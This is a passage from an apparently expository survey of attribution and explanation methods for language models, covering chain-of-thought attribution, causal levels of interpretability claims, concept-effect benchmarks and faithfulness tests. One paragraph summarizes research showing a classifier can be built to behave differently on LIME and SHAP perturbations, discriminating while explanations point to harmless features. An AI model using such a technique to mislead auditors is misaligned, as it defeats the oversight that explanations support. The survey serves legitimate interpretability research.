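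The problem is worse for models that write many steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. The answer may depend almost entirely on the last few steps, which depend on earlier steps, which depend on the prompt. An attribution that measures only direct effects would then show little connection between the prompt and the answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces these indirect effects with a method called CAGE. CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence in the prompt and the answer. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence. Then it multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the results.

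Suppose the sentence about the man's age gets 0.7 of its score from the generated sentence about his birth, 0.1 directly from the context and 0.2 from the question. The generated sentence about his birth gets 0.9 from the context and 0.1 from the question. The totals are:

- context: 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.73
- question: 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.27

An attribution that counted only direct effects would report 0.1 and 0.2, and rank the question above the context.

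If A is the table of direct scores, with one row and one column for each sentence, the table of total scores is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² contains the paths with one intermediate sentence, A³ those with two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted irrelevant sentences into a set of arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the share of the original sentences that received roughly an equal part of the total score. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. On Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for simple sentence replacement but fell from 0.160 to 0.151 for integrated gradients.

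Coverage assumes that the model uses all the original sentences about equally, but the model may not do so even if a good solution would. The researchers therefore also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In all 120 comparisons, CAGE did better than versions of the same methods that ignore indirect effects, with average gains of 11% to 16%. This is stronger evidence than the coverage result that indirect effects matter, but the test did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

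The rescaling removes from the explanation any sentence that made the answer less likely. It also makes the scores for the prompt always add up to 1, even if the model relied mostly on what it learned in training, whereas ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero. But without the rescaling, totals along long paths can grow enormously or flip between positive and negative, and CAGE with sentence replacement did worse in a test on 100 prompts. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation.

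In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present AttriCoT, which scores the steps of one written chain of reasoning by their effect on the log probability of later steps. The method needs a number of model runs proportional to the number of steps. They report that, on five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores predicted the effects of perturbations better than other methods' scores did. Both AttriCoT and CAGE need the text of the intermediate steps, so a user who sees only the final answer cannot apply them to the hidden steps.

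### When the provider withholds token probabilities

ContextCite, Captum's standard target and AttriCoT all require the probabilities of particular tokens. If these are unavailable, the simplest way to estimate the probability of a short factual answer is to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer appears. If 88 of 100 answers to a prompt give the year 1932, the probability of that answer is about 0.88, with a standard error of 0.03. Repeating this for each of ContextCite's 32 copies would take 3,200 answers. Counting also requires a rule for which answers to treat as the same, because the exact wording of a long answer hardly ever recurs.

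For longer answers, MExGen's text-only scalarizers take less computation, but one comparison isn't enough to separate the effect of a missing sentence from chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares groups of answers instead. Its method, DBSA, replaces a token with several others that have similar embeddings and collects a sample of answers for each version. It then tests whether the answers to the original and changed prompts differ more than repeated answers to the same prompt do. Each token gets an effect size and a p-value, which indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. In one example, a prompt asking for legal advice, the model's answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

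For a prompt of 50 tokens, five replacements per token and 20 answers per replacement would require 5,000 answers, plus 20 for the original prompt. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of the 50 tokens would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect, so a user should repeat the test on surprising tokens before drawing conclusions. Because DBSA replaces words with close neighbours, it measures something different from methods that delete them. Changing "severe" to "serious" in a medical prompt may not change the answers, even if deleting the word would lead the model to give very different advice.

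Another option is to use probabilities from an open model as a stand-in. This is much cheaper, but the scores describe the open model. They are informative about the original only if both models respond similarly to removals. The user can check this by deleting the top-ranked sentences and rerunning the original model.

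## Which causal claims an attribution supports, and which it does not

Deleting the top-ranked sentences and running the model again tests whether the output depends on them. The scores alone are not enough evidence for the broader conclusions people often want to draw, for example that a model treats women differently from men, that it took its answer from a particular document, or that a symptom it relied on indicates a disease.

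### Four claims about one word

Suppose an LLM reads a doctor's notes on a patient with chest pain and answers "yes" when asked whether the patient needs an urgent heart scan. An attribution gives the word "he" a high positive score. A reader might draw any of four claims from it:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deleting "he" makes "yes" less probable. | The model's output with and without the word |
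| Concept | The patient's sex affects the answer. | Outputs for notes that differ only in the patient's sex and whatever follows from it |
| Mechanism | The model inferred the patient's sex from "he" and then raised its estimate of the risk. | Experiments on the model's internal computations |
| World | Men with these symptoms are more likely to need the scan. | Data about patients |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Deleting "he" might lower the probability only because it leaves an ungrammatical sentence. The removal claim would then be true and the concept claim false. Or "he" might score zero even though the patient's sex strongly affects the prediction, because the notes also mention prostate surgery, which reveals that the patient is male. And a model can rely heavily on a patient's sex even when the disease is equally common in men and women.

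Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort causal claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association means that two things occur together. Intervention means that changing one thing changes the other, usually on average over many cases. A counterfactual concerns whether changing one thing would have changed the other in a single case, such as for one particular input. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level.

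Word deletion does unusually well on this scale because anyone can run a model on the same notes with and without "he", whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, two runs show what difference removing the word makes. If it samples its answers at random, the comparison needs many runs or access to the token probabilities. The removal claim is therefore easy to test directly, while the other three are harder.

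### Two models with the same scores

The case against reading mechanisms from attribution scores is a short argument:

1. A perturbation score averages changes in the output over a chosen set of removals.
2. Models that work differently can have the same averages.
3. So the scores do not identify how the model works.

Premise 1 holds for leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME, which differ in the removals they use and the weight they give to each.

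Two simple models, each with inputs A and B, prove premise 2. The model Either outputs 1 if at least one input is present, and the model Both outputs 1 only if both are.

| Inputs present | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of A, averaged over the two orders, is:

- Either: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5
- Both: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5

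The equal-weight linear fit gives A the same scores:

- Either: (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- Both: (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5

A and B play the same role in each model, so B also scores 0.5 every time. The linear fit has an R² of 0.67 for both models, which indicates that the inputs interact but not how. Only the intercept differs (0.25 for Either and −0.25 for Both), and highlighted text does not show the intercept. A model that outputs 0.5 when one input is present and 1 when both are would get the same scores, although its inputs do not interact.

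Leave-one-out does distinguish the two models. Removing one part from the full input leaves Either's output unchanged but changes Both's from 1 to 0, so the scores are 0 and 0 for Either and 1 and 1 for Both. But leave-one-out also gives 0 and 0 to a model that ignores its inputs and always answers 1. Any choice of averages will give some different models the same scores, because there are fewer scores than outputs. With ten parts, for example, ten numbers have to summarize 1,024 outputs.

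Even the complete table of outputs would not reveal the mechanism. Two programs can both produce the same table as Either when one checks A first and looks at B only if A is missing, and the other does the reverse. When both inputs are present, the first program uses A and the second uses B.

### Two documents that state the same fact

These toy models correspond to two common kinds of prompt. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and supplies two documents. In a redundant prompt, each document gives the year 1932. In a chained prompt, document A says that the bridge was an engineer's first, and document B says that her first bridge opened in 1932. If the model gives "1932" a probability near 1 when the documents contain enough information and near 0 otherwise, it behaves like Either on the redundant prompt and like Both on the chained one.

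Shapley values give each document about 0.5 in both prompts. Using log-odds, as ContextCite does, doesn't separate the prompts either. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, its linear fit (before any penalty) gives each document 4.60 in both. But a user who learns that 1932 is wrong and wants to stop the model from repeating it needs to remove only one document from the chained prompt, and both from the redundant one. Leave-one-out does distinguish the prompts, but it gives both redundant documents a score of zero, as it does with redundant words.

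Reporting the four probabilities themselves solves this problem for two documents. For ten, testing each document and each pair takes 55 runs besides the original. Those runs would reveal any fact that appears exactly twice but would miss one that appears three times.

None of these runs shows which of two redundant documents the model relied on, but editing one of the documents might. The user can change document A so that it gives 1936 and leave document B alone. If the model now answers 1936, it follows A when the two conflict. The conflict may itself alter how the model treats the documents, so this is an imperfect test of what happened on the original prompt, but it distinguishes possibilities that no deletion can. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They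 call the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart an "equivalence class", and recommend that researchers state this set along with their findings.

### Deletion is an intervention

A defender of attribution can reply that the scores are causal because deleting a word is an intervention. The software deliberately changes the input and records what follows. On this view, critics exaggerate the scores' limits.

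LIME deletes random words from copies of a text and records how the model's answers change, which is in effect a randomized experiment. If we instead collected a thousand real notes and compared those about men with those about women, the men might be older or more likely to smoke, and those differences could explain any gap in the model's answers. Random deletion rules this out because the software chooses which words to delete without regard to the rest of the text. Attention weights don't provide this kind of evidence, because computing them doesn't change the input.

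However, the experiment establishes only the effect of removals like those in the sample. For LIME, this is the effect of removing "he" averaged over many copies of the notes with other words missing. That average can even have the opposite sign from the effect of deleting "he" from the intact notes, as can happen with "good" in "not good". The experiment also did not test replacing "he" with "she". Some of the copies are unlike anything in the model's training data, which raises a separate doubt discussed in the next section. For methods that are both complete and linear, the impossibility theorem shows that one cannot always tell from the scores even whether a small change in a feature raises or lowers the output.

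Knowing that a change has an effect is also different from knowing how it produces that effect. A drug trial can show that a pill lowers blood pressure without showing how it works in the body. That is still a causal finding, and it is enough for many purposes.

Joshi and colleagues suggest naming the estimand, the exact quantity that a method is meant to measure. For ContextCite, this might be "the average change in the log-odds of this answer when this sentence is present, with every other sentence kept with probability one half". Naming the estimand would prevent much of the confusion, because a quantity defined this way is hard to mistake for a description of the model's reasoning.

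### Measuring the effect of a concept

The notes may convey the patient's sex through "he", "his", a first name and a medical history. Deleting one of these leaves the others in place, and deleting all of them leaves the patient's sex unknown, which still does not show how the model would treat a woman. Testing whether the patient's sex affects the output requires comparing the model's output on the original notes with its output on the notes the doctor would have written if the patient had been a woman.

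Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a large collection of such pairs, *CEBaB*, which contains 15,089 texts. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people checked each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its aim.

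If f is a classifier that predicts the number of stars, the measured effect of changing a concept from c to c′ is

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

The result is five numbers, one change in probability for each possible star rating. An explanation method has to predict them without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between its prediction and the measured effect.

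The researchers trained BERT to predict the ratings. Changing the food from negative to positive raised its prediction by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise raised it by 0.75. The human raters' scores rose by 1.84 and 0.72, so the classifier had learned roughly the right effects. The explanation methods had more trouble:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error in direction | Error in size |
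|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Takes the difference between two random sets of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | Finds another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the classifier's internal representation | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | Follows the gradient in a direction associated with the concept | 1.00 | 0.78 |
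| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 |

An error of 0 is perfect in either column. In the direction column, 1 means the estimate points in an unrelated direction, and 2 means it points the opposite way. Matching, meant as a simple baseline, beat or roughly equalled every published method on both measures. ConceptSHAP and TCAV did no better than random guesses on direction.

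The comparison was somewhat uneven because Matching and S-Learner receive the concept's new value, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive only the concept. INLP also lacks the new value but still did best on direction, though it can estimate only the effect of removing a concept.

Abraham and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP scores for words. The most similar method they tested is S-Learner, which they compare to LIME because it also imitates the original model with a simpler one. Its fair results suggest that LIME's basic idea can work for concepts if someone first labels each text with the right concepts, a step that scoring words does not include.

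### A concept and its consequences

The rewriters of the restaurant reviews kept everything else constant, which is not always the right comparison. If a male job applicant had been born a woman, her education and career might have gone differently, so more than the pronouns on the CV might change. Swapping only the pronouns measures a direct effect of gender on the model. Changing the education and work history as well measures the total effect, and a model could show either effect without the other.

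Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make these consequences explicit in *LIBERTy*. They wrote a structural causal model for each of three tasks: diagnosing a disease from a forum post, judging a CV, and predicting from an interview whether a nurse will experience workplace violence. Each model is a set of equations, with some random noise, that specifies which concepts influence which others. In the CV model, gender influences the applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience.

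To create a pair of texts, the software draws a value for each concept from the equations and gives the values to GPT-4o, along with a persona and a template taken from real writing. GPT-4o writes the text with its randomness switched off. The software then changes one concept, recalculates every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text. The noise, persona and template stay the same, so the texts differ only in the changed concept and its consequences. Each test set contains 932 to 1,317 pairs.

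Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They measured error much as Abraham and colleagues did, and added order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect on each class probability. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

The best method was again a form of matching, which uses a model trained on the same task to find similar texts. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness 0.74. It did much better on the small classifier DeBERTa (0.16 and 0.88) than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). Asking an LLM to write the changed text gave an average error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, so its rankings were no better than chance.

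That last result reverses an earlier one on the restaurant reviews, where LLM-written texts beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that an LLM is good at imitating human edits, which served as the correct answers in that dataset, but worse at predicting what else would have changed. If so, each result is correct for a different effect, and the claim that "gender affects the output" is ambiguous until someone specifies which consequences of gender may change with it.

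Toker and colleagues tested a Shapley method for concepts only on global explanations, which rank concepts by their influence across a whole dataset. In each of the two examples they print for this method, its top three included only one of the three most influential concepts. For Qwen-2.5 on workplace violence, the most influential concepts were gender, department and age, but the method chose gender, race and seniority.

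The reference effects are exact for this way of generating text, which no human-edited dataset can offer. But the texts are synthetic, GPT-4o both generated them and is one of the models tested, and the equations are not meant to describe real hiring or disease accurately. In both benchmarks, methods designed specifically for concepts often estimate the effects badly, which is a reason to measure a concept's effect with paired texts when such texts are available. Neither benchmark includes scores for single words, so the results do not show how well LIME would perform.

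### SHAP scores for features inside a model

Some researchers apply attribution to a model's internal features instead of to words, hoping to get closer to the mechanism. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a list of 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature ideally corresponds to something recognizable, such as praise or a legal term.

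The researchers trained two probes, small classifiers that use the features to predict whether a film review is positive. The linear probe was right on 76% of reviews, and the other, a small neural network, on 74%. The researchers then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to each probe's prediction. To measure actual effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 itself and recorded how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

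The scores of 116 features were compared with these effects using two correlations. The correlation of absolute values shows whether features with large scores have large effects, and the correlation of signed values shows whether positive scores go with positive effects.

| Probe and method | Correlation of sizes | Correlation of signed values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
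| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the first three correlations of sizes in the table remained significant. On the neural-network probe, the three methods agreed with each other much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them has found the features that matter.

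Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests on the linear probe survived correction, as did two of seven on the neural network. The linear probe figure overstates the evidence because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input are mathematically identical there, so one result counts three times. In a repeat of the analysis with ten random draws of 20 features, no test survived, though SHAP's average correlation of sizes for the linear probe was still 0.26 across the draws. Twenty features are too few to detect such a weak relationship reliably, so these results do not show that it vanished.

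These scores were averages over 2,000 reviews. SHAP scores for individual reviews predicted direction somewhat better. Among features active in the review, their average correlations for the two probes were 0.14 and 0.09, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. Averaging therefore made a weak signal misleading.

In a further test, the researchers edited sentences and checked whether the features that changed had higher scores than those that did not. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, this happened 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. They suspect that a deletion causes small changes across many features.

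SHAP's scores are exact for a linear probe, so these results don't reflect an error in its arithmetic. But the scores explain the probe, and the researchers deliberately measured effects in GPT-2, which contains no such probe. A feature can help a probe recognize positive reviews without GPT-2 using it to choose the next word. The scores were also for the last token only, and the study covers one layer of one small model on one task. It still bears on the mechanism claim, because it shows that applying attribution to a network's internal features does not by itself explain what the network does.

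### What interventions on internals add

Researchers can get more direct evidence about mechanism by changing the model's internal activity and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy the activity of one component from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

The two programs that behave like Either show why the kind of intervention matters. If we disable the component that reads document A, the program that checks A first uses document B and still answers 1932. Disabling a component can therefore miss redundancy, just as deleting a document can. If we instead patch in that component's activity from a run in which document A said 1936, the program that checks A first answers 1936, while the one that checks B first still answers 1932. Patching distinguishes the two programs. It also shows which part of the network the year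 passes through, and no experiment on the prompt alone can show that.

Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding too much from patching results. If patching a component changes the answer, then changing that component is sufficient to shift the output on the prompts tested. This does not show that the component is necessary, or that no other component could have the same effect, since the model may have other routes to the same answer. They endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's proposal to test both directions, by restoring a component in a run that fails and disrupting it in a run that works.

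Steering a model's behaviour also does not by itself show how the model normally produces that behaviour. Researchers can make a model refuse more requests by adding a certain pattern to its activations. This lets them control refusal, but the pattern may mix several concepts or change the activations in a way that never occurs when the model refuses on its own. The case that the model itself uses the pattern would be stronger if adding it had the same effect on very different prompts and little effect on unrelated behaviour.

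Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method justified. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues describe it as a sign of unsettled terminology more than of unreliable findings.

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much causal theory. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others favour choosing practical tasks that resemble the final goal and judging methods by whether they help. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task tells us about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail on the goal. The disagreement matters less when the task and the goal are the same. For example, someone who uses attributions to shorten a prompt can measure whether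 the answers improve, and does not need to know the mechanism. But past success is not enough to assure us that a model will keep refusing dangerous requests of a kind that nobody has tried yet.

### From the model to the world

An explanation can be entirely right about a model and wrong about its subject. The simulated CVs provide a clear case, because the true effects there are known. Toker and colleagues measured the total change in predicted probabilities when one concept changed, and compared it with the effect of that concept on the actual quality labels:

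| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's predictions | True effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.91 |

A perfect explanation of GPT-4o would show that age matters less than race, even though age matters most in the simulated world. Toker and colleagues believe that training to reduce bias made GPT-4o less sensitive to these characteristics. Lower sensitivity may be desirable in a hiring tool, but it makes GPT-4o a poor guide to how the labels came about.

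Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that explaining only models that predict well is not enough to support causal claims about the world. Accuracy shows that a model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model. Even perfect accuracy and faithfulness together do not show that the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

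DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied neural networks that had learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Explanations highlighted parts of the lungs but also the left and right markers that technicians place on the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the explanations were correct that the networks relied on the markers. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

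That fault was discovered because the coincidence did not hold elsewhere. Oh and Jin next consider a misleading cue that holds in every hospital where anyone can test, and suggest patient positioning as an example. A model that relies on positioning and a model that detects the disease would make the same predictions on all the available images, so testing more images of the same kind could not distinguish them. Someone would have to alter an image deliberately or find a ward that positions every patient identically, and both require knowledge about X-rays and patients that the model and its explanation do not contain.

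In their last case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading cue. Two such models can still compute their answers by different internal steps, only one of which resembles the real process, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who knows only that her model is accurate and its explanation faithful cannot tell which of the two models she has, so her explanation would describe the real process only by luck.

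Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions even if nobody understands how it works, but they do not extend this to causal claims. A doctor may be justified in believing an accurate model's diagnosis, but the model's accuracy does not justify her in believing that the highlighted region causes the disease. If designers build known causes into a model, Oh and Jin argue, any causal knowledge in the explanation comes from the designers.

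Their argument concerns what accuracy and faithfulness can establish without other premises, so it does not rule out attributions as evidence. They distinguish a strong reading, on which the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works, from a weak reading, on which it suggests how the phenomenon might work. They reject the strong reading and accept the weak one if existing theory, comparable systems or a possible experiment gives scientists a reason to take the suggestion seriously. In the heart scan example, a high score for "he" could reasonably lead a researcher to ask whether men with these symptoms have more heart disease. She would have to answer that from patients' records, without counting the model's score as another data point.

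## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's answer depended on. A high score for "he" can help a reader ask a useful question about heart disease only if the answer depended on "he". Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing the words that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction falls. This test is simple, but the remaining text is often nonsense, and the test favours explanation methods that also work by removing words.

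### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Lyu and colleagues show that an explanation can have one quality without the other. A complete copy of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could understand it. If we asked readers which words they would rely on themselves and presented their answers as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

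An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge has no reason to investigate further.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement of the explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The tests should not use the correct answers to the task either, since a faithful method must also explain the model's mistakes. If a classifier labels a glowing review negative because the review mentions a war, a faithful explanation highlights "war", even if that looks odd to a reader.

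Better user decisions are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasons. The original LIME experiments in which people picked the better newsgroup classifier therefore measured usefulness, while the experiment that checked whether LIME recovered the words used by readable classifiers tested faithfulness.

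### Behaviour and mechanism

The phrase "reasoning process" is ambiguous. An explanation can be faithful to a model's behaviour, if it correctly describes how the output depends on the input, or to its mechanism, if it correctly describes the model's internal steps. Running the model on changed inputs can test only faithfulness to behaviour, because models with different mechanisms can give identical outputs.

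Jacovi and Goldberg found that some published tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They call this the model assumption. It is the basis for requiring implementation invariance, a requirement that Lyu and colleagues reject.

Other tests assume that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning must also be similar. Lyu and colleagues question this assumption with the example of two photographs of a cat that differ only in fur length. A network might recognize the cat by its body in one photograph and by its ears in the other, so an explanation that changes between them could be correct. Instability makes an explanation harder to use but does not prove it unfaithful.

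Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They prefer to measure the degree of faithfulness for a particular model, task or group of inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

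The two most widely used measures come from earlier work that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned into a standard benchmark with seven text datasets. Let x be the text, r the words that the explanation ranks highest, and f the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the probability of the model's original prediction. It also has low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should leave that probability almost unchanged.

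Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb film, deeply moving" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Explanation A ranks the words "superb", "moving", "deeply", "film". Explanation B ranks them "film", "deeply", "superb", "moving". A deletion curve plots the probability as we remove the words in ranked order, and an insertion curve plots it as we add them to an empty text in the same order.

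| Words removed or added | A, deletion | A, insertion | B, deletion | B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

If r is the top two words, A has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. B has 0.01 and 0.40, so A is better on both. A is also better when measured by area, where a good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

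Removing several words at once reveals redundancy that leave-one-out scores do not show. Deleting "superb" alone lowers the probability by 0.10, and deleting "moving" alone lowers it by 0.05 (the probability without "moving" comes from the third step of B's insertion curve). But deleting both lowers it by 0.40.

The result also depends on how many words count as top-scoring. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the drop over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens, and call this average the area over the perturbation curve. For a model that generates text, any target score can replace f. The log-probability drop used to evaluate ContextCite is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, and the linear datamodeling score extends the idea to random removals.

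DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights and a simple gradient method on BERT and older classifiers. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for the gradient, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking. Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence on five datasets, but its comprehensiveness was lower than LIME's on all seven, meaning that its top words mattered less to the predictions.

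### Fragments unlike anything in the training data

A text with missing words is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model was trained on. LIME and deletion tests both assume that the model still gives usable answers on such texts.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that networks can respond oddly to fragments of their input. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance score as long as the prediction stays the same. One network read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When they reduced the question to the single word "did" and left the paragraph intact, the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By the formula above, "did"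 has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. This is better than the whole question's score of 0, although "did" gives no clue to what the question was.

Such cases were common on this dataset, where input reduction shortened questions to 2.3 words on average without changing the network's answers. People scored an F1 of 31.7 on the reduced questions, compared with 80.6 on the originals. Asked to choose between a reduced question and one with randomly deleted words, people preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

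The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, even though the paragraph described two teams and nobody could answer without that word. Feng and colleagues argue that the score correctly showed how little the network relied on "Broncos", and that the fault lay with the network, which had never learned to be less confident about incomplete questions. But scores could also shift abruptly. In another question, removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

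Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can build a classifier to behave differently on LIME's perturbations than on real data. Such a classifier can discriminate in its real decisions while the explanation points to harmless features.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject the usual reason, which is that we cannot tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from the unfamiliar input. They reply that for a given trained model there is no ambiguity, because replacing the words is what changed the prediction. A model familiar with such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

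Hase and colleagues' own objection is that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of its weights, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary and explained by replacing each word with a mask token, a marker for a hidden word. Every score then compares a real word with the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. If one training run happened to give the mask token a probability of 0.30 and another gave it 0.70, a word that gets 0.60 from both classifiers would score +0.30 in the first and −0.10 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it.

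How much this matters depends on the question. A user who plans to delete a sentence from a prompt needs to know how the model actually responds to the remaining text, however odd it is. But the model's response to a broken sentence is poor evidence of what it has learned about "he".

### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

When r contains only one word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, so no method can score higher than leave-one-out on that test. Lyu and colleagues consider this the most fundamental problem with removal tests, because such tests use one explanation method as the standard of truth for all the others.

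When a text has more words, software can search for the set of words that scores best on the test. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. Across five datasets and two kinds of training, random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, while LIME had better comprehensiveness in seven of ten. A search that improved ten random sets step by step had the best score in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

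Random search uses the test score to pick its answer, whereas LIME fits one formula to many combinations of words and does not use that score, so the comparison does not show that LIME is worse than guessing. The searches show that a method can score high by optimizing for the test. They may also find something real, since Lyu and colleagues note that a search-based method performed decently on several other measures.

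LIME's lead over gradients and attention in *ERASER* calls for the same caution as ContextCite's results, because LIME and the test both delete words, while gradients and attention do not.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by planting a known cue in the data. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers reassign the labels of reviews at random, so that the original words no longer predict them. They then change every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A classifier that beats chance on these data must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to highlight them. This tests an explanation without deleting any words, but the cue is much simpler than most cues in real text. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement for a method, though failing it is cause for concern.

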